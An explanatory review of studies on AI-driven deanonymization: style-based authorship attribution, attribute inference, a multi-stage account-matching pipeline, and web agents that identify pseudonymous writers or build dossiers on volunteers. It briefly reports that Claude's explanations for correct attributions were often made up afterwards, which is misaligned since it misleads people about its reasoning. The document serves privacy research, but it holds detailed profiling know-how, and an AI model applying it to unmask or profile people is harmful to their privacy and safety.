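A model can name the right person without recognising their style, by using information about who works on the subject or a clue in the text, such as a reference to the writer's own research. In a set of 1,559 published peer reviews, Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

They also tested how often the topic alone was enough to identify an author. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, received only five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and had to name two researchers who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when it received the title and abstract, and to 76% when it received the full text and was asked who wrote it. The topic helped much less with peer reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the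 time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28% when it read the review itself.

The full text also adds arguments, examples and opinions, so these gains can't all be due to style. Human experts can use such clues too, though less well. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026), researchers and language models tried to pick a paper's author from a group of closely related experts. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

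The models' own explanations don't establish whether they relied on style or content. In the study by Desai and colleagues, explanations for correct answers were more likely to mention technical reasoning and earlier research, which suggests that content was important. But Piper found that Claude's reasons were often nonsense even when the name was right, and concluded that the model made them up afterwards. Even a factually accurate explanation may not be the real reason for the answer.

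A model generally has to be familiar with a writer already to identify them, whatever clues it uses. Desai and colleagues showed models only a name or username and had them rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Extra reasoning helped most with writers between these extremes. For Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest.

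A model may be able to identify people from their writing even when it says it doesn't know them. *Claude knows who you are* reports that Claude could do this with its author, who claims to be one of the most minor personalities on the internet. In Desai and colleagues' data, more than half of the Reddit comments that Google's Gemini 4 Argon attributed correctly came from accounts it had rated as unfamiliar.

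### Disguising a style

In 2012, Narayanan wrote that deliberately changing one's style seemed to defeat the methods of the time. Those methods relied on a fixed list of features, whereas a language model can also use a text's subject and argument. Disguising one's style also takes constant effort and doesn't protect texts that are already online. Piper thinks that people with a lot of public writing are safe only if they have kept the style of their pseudonymous writing separate for years.

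Having a language model rewrite the text is easier. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Then they asked Opus 5.5 to name the authors of the originals and of two rewritten versions.

| Type of text | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
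| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting eliminated more than half of the correct identifications for the private reviews, which the researchers and two students had contributed from their own files, probably because those identifications depended heavily on style. It eliminated very few for the papers, presumably because their subject and argument still indicated who had written them. Rewriting also did little to hide well-known writers. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before rewriting and of 27.5 on average afterwards.

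Zhang and Zhang propose a more targeted method: the model first tries to identify the author, then uses its own reasoning to decide what to rewrite. They report that this makes authors considerably harder to identify without changing the meaning. Authors seem to be even harder to identify when a language model wrote most of the text. Fable 5.2 named 45% of the reviewers whose published reviews were classified as human-written by Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, but only 3.5% of those whose reviews Pangram classified as AI-written. These were different reviewers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the AI. People who want to keep their own argument and examples in the text have to accept some risk or also remove identifying facts.

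People could also disguise their writing by imitating somebody else, which can put that person at risk. For each of 565 accounts, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. The model then attributed at least one of the fakes to the target for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it both knew and could identify from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so a human reader might not have been fooled. But anyone who treats a match in style as proof could blame the person who was imitated.

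### People with little public writing

For an ordinary person with few public texts, style alone will rarely lead to a name. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 2% of Reddit comments from accounts that had not posted in the same forum over the previous year, and 13% from accounts with 1 to 50 posts there. It named the writer of 4% of stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads. These figures include any help from content, so style alone would probably identify fewer writers. But models are improving quickly, and Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified none of the Reddit users who hadn't posted in the forum over the previous year and none of the story writers without a Goodreads profile.

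In theory, writing style could be enough to identify someone. Singling out one of the 490 million people in the English-speaking world takes about 29 bits of information, and dynomight guesses that writing style contains about 50. To get that number, dynomight counts one bit for each habit on a long list, but a few short posts would reveal only some of those habits.

Writing little under a real name gives less protection to people who post a lot under a pseudonym. Fable 5.2 recognised 69% of comments from Reddit accounts with more than 500 posts in the same forum over a year, and most of these users are presumably not famous. If one of them opens a second account to discuss an illness, a model might link it to the first. The user's real name would still be unknown, but the illness would be connected to years of their other posts.

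A small candidate pool also makes the task easier. Picking one employee out of 50 takes only 5.6 bits of information, and an employer trying to identify who wrote an anonymous complaint already has everyone's emails to compare it with. The poor results in PAN's 2022 task suggest that this comparison would often fail, but an employer may act on a weak match anyway.

Style matching can wrongly identify someone close to the real author. When Piper tried passages by friends who had published little, Claude failed to name them and often named mutual friends instead, perhaps because people in the same circle pick up each other's writing habits. Narayanan expected investigators to use style mainly to produce a shortlist, which they could then check against other evidence, such as where the author lives and what they write about.

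## Matching accounts at scale with language models

An investigator checking a shortlist of possible authors needs facts about the writer, such as where they live and what they do for a living. Most people don't state these facts in their posts, but they leave clues. Researchers call working out personal facts from such clues attribute inference. Language models have made attribute inference cheap, and they can also compare the inferred facts with thousands of other accounts and pick the one most likely to belong to the same person.

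### Inferring facts from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

To measure this ability, the researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They spent about 13 minutes reading each profile and recorded up to eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Unlike the model, they could see which forum each comment came from and could look things up in the harder cases. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the model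 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than a human reader.

These percentages measure how often the model agreed with careful readers, because nobody checked the answers with the account owners. If an owner had lied about their age for years, the model and the readers would probably have made the same mistake.

Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because clues such as regional slang remained.

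Even fairly accurate guesses work badly as strict search filters. GPT-4 was right about location 86.2% of the time and about age 78.3% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would correctly guess sex, location and age together for only about 66% of people. An investigator who ruled out anyone who didn't match all three guesses would rule out the right person about a third of the time. A matching method has to tolerate some wrong facts, as the Netflix attack did.

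*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that drops the fixed list of attributes and divides the work among four language-model agents. One plans, one downloads a user's posts, one infers facts from them in small batches, and one merges the new facts into a profile and resolves contradictions. Each fact comes with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

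The researchers ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written an average of 857 posts and comments. They discarded facts with a confidence below 4, which left about 86 facts per user. Two researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts by hand and agreed with every one that had a confidence of 4 or 5. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier, but many had revealed where they lived or what they had studied. More than half of all the facts concerned sensitive matters such as health, money or family.

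Du and colleagues also report that users who disclosed sensitive facts tended to disclose fewer identifying ones, but their scoring method almost guarantees this result, so it offers little reassurance. They ranked ten types of fact by how sensitive they were and by how identifying they were, and the second ranking is nearly the reverse of the first. A user who discloses many health facts therefore automatically gets a high sensitivity score and a low identifiability score.

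To see whether the profiles could lead to a name, the researchers manually searched LinkedIn for the ten users with the most identifying facts. This left between one and five LinkedIn profiles per user, compared with between 37 and 89 using facts extracted with the earlier method of Staab and colleagues. For one user, only one LinkedIn profile matched the location, occupation, education and gender. It also matched the age and language, but nobody confirmed the match with the person.

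The search narrowed the candidates much further for people who had written more. In a separate check with five randomly chosen users per group, it left 88 LinkedIn profiles for users with fewer than 300 comments and 10 for users with more than 800.

Building a profile with GPT-4 cost about $0.59 and took 30 seconds. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about an hour, which they valued at $30.

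### The four-stage pipeline

AutoProfiler only builds profiles, because Du and colleagues left out automatic deanonymization on ethical grounds. Lermen and colleagues automated the matching as well. Their pipeline starts with one profile, called the query, and a candidate pool of other profiles. It either returns the candidate most likely to belong to the same person as the query or abstains. Its four stages are Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate.

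Extract turns each account's posts into a short profile. For example, a model could take the sentence about coming home from the ward at 3 a.m. to feed the bees and record that the writer works nights in a hospital and keeps bees. The profile replaces the hand-made table that older methods needed. Extraction can also introduce mistakes that the later stages cannot detect, for instance if the writer had only been visiting a patient. Details that the model leaves out are usually lost. In one experiment, the researchers had to drop 83 users because the model refused to summarise their posts, and two more because nothing informative remained after filtering.

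Search converts every profile into an embedding and looks for the candidates closest to the query. It measures closeness by the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The calculation takes little enough computing power to run for every candidate. A language model would need almost 88 million readings to compare 987 queries with 89,000 candidates one pair at a time. Search instead produces a shortlist of 15 or 100 candidates for each query.

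In a test on Reddit, the right account ranked first for about 60% of queries and in the top 15 for about 80%. The later stages use only this shortlist, so they could not recover the remaining fifth. The similarity score is also a poor guide to whether a match exists, because someone with common interests resembles many strangers. When the researchers added queries that had no match, ranking all the queries by their best similarity score separated those with a match from those without barely better than chance.

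The Reason stage gives the query and the shortlist to a language model, which picks the most likely match. Suppose one candidate shares the hospital worker's city, football team and love of dogs, while another mentions night shifts and a beehive. The first may have the closer embedding, but a language model comparing the profiles can pick the second because the facts it shares are rarer. It can also reject a candidate whose age or family history contradicts the query. In two of the experiments, a cheaper model chose the match and a stronger one checked it. This kept the cost down because the stronger model processed only one pair per query. This stage fails when a stranger shares several unusual facts with the query, or when one person's two accounts reveal different facts about them.

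Calibrate gives each proposed match a score, so that the attacker can discard any below a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the model's own stated confidence. The researchers also tried a tournament, in which a model looks at two proposed matches at a time and picks the more plausible one. After each round, the program updates the ratings and pairs up matches with similar ratings, as in many chess tournaments. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests:

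P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the ratings of the two proposed matches. Fifteen rounds of about 2,500 comparisons come to 37,500, whereas comparing every pair of 5,000 proposed matches would take 12.5 million.

A tournament needs thousands of queries, so it is useless to someone looking for one person. It also needs a good judge. In an experiment on film discussions, a tournament judged by a small model found 3.6% of users at 90% precision. The figure was 8.7% using the confidence scores of the stronger model that had checked the matches.

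The threshold sets the trade-off between precision and recall. To report "recall at 99% precision", the researchers find the threshold at which 99% of the proposed matches are correct and count how many users the pipeline finds there. They can do this because they know the correct matches. A real attacker would instead have to choose a threshold by testing the pipeline on accounts whose owners are already known.

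### Three experiments with known answers

A realistic test would unmask people who want to stay hidden, and the researchers would have no way to check the answers. Lermen and colleagues therefore either took accounts whose owners had openly linked them and removed the link, or split one account's history into two profiles and tried to reunite them. In the main results of all three experiments, every profile they searched for had a match among the candidates.

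The first experiment tested whether 987 LinkedIn profiles could be matched to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. A language model had removed names, web links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News profiles.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix attack to 332 features such as employers, cities and programming languages. Its top match was correct for only 5.1% of queries. It also could not reliably separate correct matches from wrong ones, so its recall at high precision was close to zero.

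Another experiment tested whether the pipeline could link two periods of the same person's Reddit activity. The researchers chose users with at least three years of activity and split each history into an earlier and a later profile, with at least 100 comments in each. They discarded the year in between so that the pipeline couldn't simply match comments about the same news. The pipeline then tried to match 5,000 earlier profiles with a pool of 10,000 later ones. The classical method could use only the list of forums in which each user had posted.

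The table gives recall at two levels of precision. Only the Reddit experiment used the tournament.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit over time, 90% precision | Reddit over time, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and Reason | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
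| Search, Reason and tournament | – | – | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the LinkedIn experiment, a recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from Reason, which increased recall tenfold at this precision. More computation during reasoning raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%, but it made no real difference at 90% precision. The extra computation seems to help mainly in telling near-certain matches from merely plausible ones.

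The 45.1% recall figure is imprecise. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% for the same pool and precision. When only four or five errors determine the threshold, one or two additional high-confidence mistakes can change recall considerably.

On Reddit, the tournament contributed more than Reason did. It nearly doubled recall at 99% precision, which suggests that the pipeline had often found the right account but had not reliably separated correct matches from incorrect ones. At 90% precision, the full pipeline found 67.3% of users, not far below the limit of about 80% set by the shortlist.

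The remaining experiment is the closest to the original Netflix attack. The researchers chose 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the site's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. A language model reduced each user's posts to a list of film reviews with titles, dates and ratings, and the pipeline tried to match users' reviews in the large forum to their reviews in the smaller ones. It matched only 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, though the classical method matched almost none at 99%. The match rate depended heavily on how many films a user had discussed in both places.

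| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Eight ratings were enough to single out nearly every record in the Netflix data, but ten films in common on Reddit led to a match only about half the time. Netflix recorded an exact rating and date for each film. Reddit users seldom give a numerical rating, so the model had to estimate one from the comment's tone. They may also discuss a film months after watching it.

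The poor results for most users therefore have more to do with the evidence than with any weakness of language models at this kind of task. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that when the data are already organized, language-model agents match or beat the classical method at picking out a Netflix record from a fixed pool. The agents worked from a few imprecise ratings, and nobody had to set in advance how closely the ratings had to agree.

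### The effect of a larger pool

A larger candidate pool contains more people who resemble the target by chance. To measure the effect, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn experiment with smaller samples of the Hacker News pool. They then fitted a line to the results and extended it to pools they had not tested:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of candidates, and recall is measured at 90% precision. Each tenfold increase in N lowers recall by about 9 percentage points with Search and Reason, and by about 14 with Search alone.

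| Candidates | Search and Reason | Search alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% | Extrapolated |

The pipeline worked well in tests with tens of thousands of candidates. The figure for 100 million is much weaker evidence because it is extrapolated to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any tested. Search and Reason lost 5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and 8 points between 10,000 and 89,000. If the losses keep growing, the extrapolation is too optimistic.

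In the experiment on Reddit histories, the researchers tested pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. From these results, they extrapolate a recall of about 35% at 90% precision with a million candidates, but warn that the margin of error is large. An attacker who already knows the target's city or profession can start with a much smaller pool.

### When most targets have no match

Precision also falls when few targets have a match in the pool. For example, most people on LinkedIn have never written on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how much precision drops.

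Let π be the fraction of queries that have a match in the pool. Precision depends on π and three rates:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of matchable queries for which the system returns a wrong account. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unmatchable queries for which the system returns any account.

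Suppose that TPR is 0.5, FMR is 0.02 and FPIR is 0.01. These rates are invented, and the table applies them to 10,000 queries.

| π | Queries with a match | Right answers | Wrong answers, match exists | Wrong answers, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |

In the last row, 9,900 people have no match and only 100 have one, so two out of three names are wrong.

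An attacker can raise the threshold to restore precision, but will then find fewer people. To measure how many could still be found, Lermen and colleagues expanded the experiment on Reddit histories with about 5,000 users who had no match. They used only Search and Reason, because the tournament compares queries with each other and they would have had to rerun it many times. They report a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even when only one query in 10,000 has a match. They conjecture that even where almost nobody is identifiable, the pipeline could still find some of the people who are.

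A fraction this small is realistic for some searches. Du and colleagues put LinkedIn's membership at more than a billion. Even if all 89,000 Hacker News users in the pool had a LinkedIn profile, no more than about one LinkedIn member in 11,000 would have a match. The fraction would be much higher in a search limited to programmers.

But 5,000 unmatchable users are too few to establish 9% recall at 90% precision. If only one query in 10,000 has a match, the pipeline can reach those figures only if it wrongly names somebody for no more than about one in a million unmatchable queries. A single such mistake in the test would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at the chosen threshold. That is good evidence that the pipeline can keep false matches rare, but it doesn't show that the true rate is below one in a million. If the true rate were one in 10,000,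 a test of this size would still find no mistakes about 61% of the time, and the real precision would be about 8%.

### How well the tests represent real accounts

The owners of the Hacker News accounts had not tried to hide their identities, and the cleaning rules did not remove their institutions, interests or the names of colleagues. The measured recall may therefore be too high.

Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary accounts. Even if it does, precision could fall, because ordinary users may be more careful and harder to identify. In the LinkedIn experiment, the pipeline was right for 45.1% of queries and wrong for about 0.46%, a precision of 99%. If it were right for only 5% of queries and wrong just as often as before, precision would be about 92%. If it were right for only 1%, precision would be about 69%. The matches would still be worth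 taking seriously, but an attacker would have to check them before relying on them.

The Reddit experiments avoid this problem because the users didn't have to link anything. Their weakness is that both halves of a divided account come from someone who was using a single identity. A person with a second account for discussing an illness may deliberately keep their job, city and hobbies out of it. The year-long gap makes the test harder but doesn't reproduce that caution. The experiment is more like linking an abandoned account to its replacement, which the researchers also give as an example. They admit that people may behave differently on separate platforms, but argue that one flawed design is unlikely to explain success in several quite different experiments.

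That argument is convincing for the comparison between methods, because language models did far better than the classical method in every test, even though the tests were biased in different ways. It is less convincing for the percentages, because all the experiments relied on people who had left enough text behind. The Reddit histories came only from users with at least 200 comments, and the film experiment included only people who had mentioned at least one film in both places.

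The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They take the fact that more reasoning improved the results as evidence that memory alone can't explain them. But Desai and colleagues later found that more reasoning also helped models that were working from memory alone, which they compare to how it helps a model recall rare facts. The improvement is therefore compatible with a large role for memory.

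The pipeline's design probably limits how much the model's memory of its training data contributes, at least in the experiment on Reddit histories. The model that chose a match in that experiment saw only short lists of traits, which are harder to recognise than the original posts. Lermen and colleagues also argue that memory would not make the threat any less real for people on platforms in the training data. That is true, but if memory contributed much, the measured recall would be too high for accounts that no model has seen, such as those opened recently.

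Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing the people or the texts. Du and colleagues also tested AutoProfiler on 300 synthetic users whose attributes were known in advance. With GPT-4, it correctly inferred the occupations of 95.4% of them, compared with 73.9% for Staab and colleagues' method. But these synthetic users averaged only 26 comments each, against 857 for the real Reddit users, so the test leaves out much of the irrelevant and contradictory material in a real user's history.

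*AgentDoxx* (2026) uses invented texts about real people. The researchers first tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real interviews from which the names had been removed. After several rounds of checking, they considered 43 matches (3.4%) verified, but they had no official list of names to confirm them. They also couldn't tell how many of the other participants were identifiable. They therefore created 822 synthetic interviews from public information about people whose identities they knew, which let them score every answer. But because these interviews were built from public facts, their clues may lead back to the person more reliably than remarks made in confidence.

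## Agents that search the open web for a person

Lermen and colleagues' pipeline picks a match from a list of candidates that somebody has to collect first. A person who wants to know who runs an account seldom has such a list. A web agent doesn't need one, because it finds candidates as it searches. It can also start from a name and look for whatever that person has left online, including pseudonymous accounts.

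### How the agent searches

The agent guesses who the person is, or where a trace of them might be, and runs a search to test the guess. It then compares the results with the facts it already has. If they conflict, it drops the guess and tries another. If they fit, it looks for further confirmation. It repeats this until the evidence seems strong enough to name somebody, or until it runs out of leads or money.

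To identify the writer who came home from the ward at 3 a.m. to feed the bees, an agent might first guess that the writer is a nurse and search for nurses who keep bees in the city named in another post. It finds a newspaper article about one but drops the name because this nurse retired long before the post about the ward. The agent tries doctors next and finds a beekeeping club's newsletter welcoming a junior doctor who joined last spring. A careful agent then tries to disprove the match, for instance by checking whether the doctor ever lived abroad, as the writer once did.

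The same cycle has ordinary uses. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an agent that compiles dossiers on individual scholars from many sources, to help document the practical effects of their research. For up to 25 turns, the agent alternates between planning its next objective and searching the web and five research databases. A separate step then checks for gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources. An agent that unmasks people needs much the same planning, searching and checking parts.

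An agent searching the open web can compare only the people its searches turn up. A program with a fixed pool of candidates scores everyone in it, so it can check how far the best candidate is ahead of the second best, as the Netflix attack did. Suppose three doctors in the city keep bees and fit everything the writer has said, but only one appears in a newsletter that the agent finds. The agent sees a perfect fit and no rival, but the chance that it has the right doctor is only one in three.

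An agent can choose what evidence to collect, whereas a pipeline has to work with whatever facts it extracted at the start. If an agent is down to two equally likely candidates, it needs only one more bit of information, and it can search for a fact that separates those two people. It also never has to read about most of the population, while a pipeline needs a profile of every candidate. But matching a whole forum with an agent is expensive, because it has to start a new search for each target.

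### Tests on accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues tested a web agent on the 338 Hacker News users mentioned earlier, who had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model first summarised each user's comments and submissions as a list of stated and inferred facts about their background, career and interests. The researchers then removed personal web addresses, social media handles and code repositories, which lead directly to the owner. As in the pipeline test, they left in institutions, interests and the names of people the user knew, reasoning that each was too broad to identify someone on its own. The agent received the edited list and could search the web freely.

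The agent named the right person for 226 users (67% recall) and the wrong person for 25, and it abstained on 86. The published counts don't account for one remaining user. Precision was 90% (95% confidence interval, 86% to 93%). Each search cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6, including failed searches.

The cleaning rules probably made these profiles easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A colleague's name, an employer and a job title may together narrow the candidates to a handful of people, even though none of these details identifies a user on its own.

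The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people who discussed their careers. Recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%. These users were probably easier to find than most people on Reddit, since academics publish under their own names and people who discuss their careers reveal facts that an employer's website may confirm.

The tests have two technical weaknesses. First, the agent either gives a name or abstains, so the tests give only one pair of precision and recall figures. An attacker who wanted 99% precision could not raise a threshold to get it, as they could with the pipeline. Second, the agent relies on a commercial search engine whose workings are secret, so nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the language model and how much from the search engine.

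### Scientists in published interviews

A public collection of interviews made it possible to test agents on people whose names really were missing. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced an AI tool that conducts interviews and published transcripts of 1,250 conversations with professionals about how they use AI, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic had removed some details from the transcripts.

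The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final result. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to identify the 24 interviews that discussed published work. For each interview, an agent searched the web for publications that matched the project. It rated its confidence in each candidate on a five-step scale and gave reasons for and against the match. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches with the top rating.

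Seven interviews received a top-rated match. Li read the transcripts and the publications and accepted six matches because each transcript and paper agreed on fine details such as methods, timelines and team make-up. In the seventh case, the right paper wasn't online yet, probably because the project was still under review. The agent instead found earlier papers with overlapping authors and very similar methods. Li did not count this as a success but thought someone could probably still identify the scientist.

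Matching a transcript to a publication doesn't always identify the speaker. Some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which have only one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the transcript also reveals the speaker's role in the project.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got similar results from ordinary chat services with web search, without writing any code. In several interviews, no single answer was enough to identify the project, but the AI interviewer kept asking follow-up questions until the combined answers were enough to identify it.

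Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 interviews, from the same set, in which scientists talked about past research. It named 11 people and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers compared each named person's academic profile with the transcript. They judged nine matches correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the profile.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches proposed | Matches accepted by hand | What counted as a match |
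|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 7 | 6 | A publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 11 | 9 | A person |

Lermen and colleagues estimate that they found 50% more matches than Li, but say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either result. Anthropic has not published the participants' names, so a checker can only judge how well a match fits, using the same transcript and publications that led the agent to it. Researchers from two laboratories working on the same narrow problem might both fit, and two authors of one paper almost certainly would. Even if the hand-checking was perfect, 11 names are too few to estimate precision reliably. Nine correct out of 11 is a precision of 82%, but the result is compatible with a true precision from about 52% to 95%.

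Recall is even less certain, because some of the scientists may have left nothing online that matches their interview, and nobody knows how many are identifiable. The six and nine accepted matches are about a quarter of the interviews that each study searched, or 5% and 7% of all 125, but none of these figures measures recall. Studies of open-web search often have this problem. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* could measure an agent's recall only against the scholars' web pages that the agent or a human searcher had found, so pages that both missed didn't count against the agent.

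In *AgentDoxx*, which covered all 1,250 interviews, the same transcript could also lead to different candidates from run to run, because the model writes new search queries each time. This happened most with common occupations, such as freelance artists. Of the results that the researchers sorted by type, 61 named an individual, three named a business, and 60 only led back to the published interviews.

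Repeating a search finds more people but also makes a mistake more likely. If a single run had a 2% chance of confidently naming the wrong person, five independent runs would have a nearly 10% chance of doing so at least once.

The day after the interviews came out, Li wrote to Anthropic and suggested that it take them down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and knew not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026, it had clarified the description of the dataset but done nothing else.

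Participants could easily have misjudged the risk. Li notes that the script for the general workforce included a promise that nobody would attribute participants' answers to them personally. It is also hard to describe a research project in detail without identifying it. Some of the scientists had expressed doubts about their own technical skills or criticised colleagues. If agents did not match an interview to a person in January 2026, they may do so later, because the paper it describes has since been published or the agents have improved.

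### Dossiers on volunteers

An agent that starts with a name doesn't have to identify its target, so it can use its whole budget to look for what the target has not made public. Paleka and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on consenting participants. The participants could confirm or reject findings whose accuracy an outsider could only have guessed.

SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes an agent that needed only a name and enough extra information to tell the person apart from others with the same name. The agent searched social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. Anyone can query these sources, though some charge. The researchers gave the agent no access to closed government or company systems.

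The agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each to produce. The 89 volunteers who read their whole dossier and completed an evaluation rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average.

About 80% of participants found at least one thing that surprised them or seemed very hard to discover, and the median number of surprises was 11. Some participants (27%) thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. The median participant estimated that a human would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all.

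Many of the surprises came from combining facts that looked harmless separately. Paleka and colleagues report that in one dossier, the agent compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped. The participant confirmed that this revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". As far as another participant knew, their home address appeared nowhere online, but the agent worked it out from the domain name of the family's email addresses, which abbreviated the street and house number.

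Some participants had been careful about what they published and were exposed anyway. One had never publicly mentioned being the child of a senior military officer, and neither had the officer, but the agent connected them. Another participant's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the participant's friends didn't know. SecurityLab reports that some unexpected findings came from material that relatives and acquaintances had put online. People often have no control over such material, which could include a cousin's wedding photographs or a club's old newsletter.

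Besides running ordinary web searches, the agent sometimes guessed the addresses of web pages it had found no link to. It also inferred time zones from the timestamps that programmers' tools attach to each change in their code. A few years of these timestamps can show roughly where somebody lived and when they moved or travelled.

The agent found accounts that their owners had kept separate from their names. 爱范儿 mentions a volunteer whose long-used anonymous social media account appeared in the dossier. A stalker or an employer would also start with a known person and look for their accounts. The agent first collects details about the person, including their cities, jobs, interests and travels, and can then compare any account it finds with those details. An agent that starts with the account has only what its owner wrote there. But an agent that starts with the person still has to find the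 right account among hundreds of millions, and a few successes don't show how often it can do that.

Simpler versions of this work don't need a purpose-built agent. For *Profiling for Pennies*, researchers gave a commercial AI platform a person's name and asked it to summarize what was public about them. The answer covered the person's nationality, education, career and research interests. It also included parts of several email addresses and phone numbers, and locations the system inferred from the person's workplace and publications.

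Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial-recognition company Clearview is testing a similar tool that starts with a face. After matching a photograph, the tool can search for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

### The comparison with investigators

The volunteers' estimate of 30 hours was a guess, since most people have never investigated anybody. Paleka and colleagues therefore also compared the agent with three professional investigators. The agent and the investigators received 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on subjects such as their families, relationships and homes. The investigators charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

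SecurityLab reports that the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly after about four hours per case, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, hence the paper's figure of 18 times lower cost. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

The 88 questions covered seven people, an average of about 12.6 per person. The last column of the table shows the cost of a case divided by the number of correct answers.

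| | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

Raising the agent's spending from $16 to $70 per person produced about three more correct answers, at roughly $19 each. These answers cost eight times as much as the earlier ones, but less than half as much as the investigators' answers.

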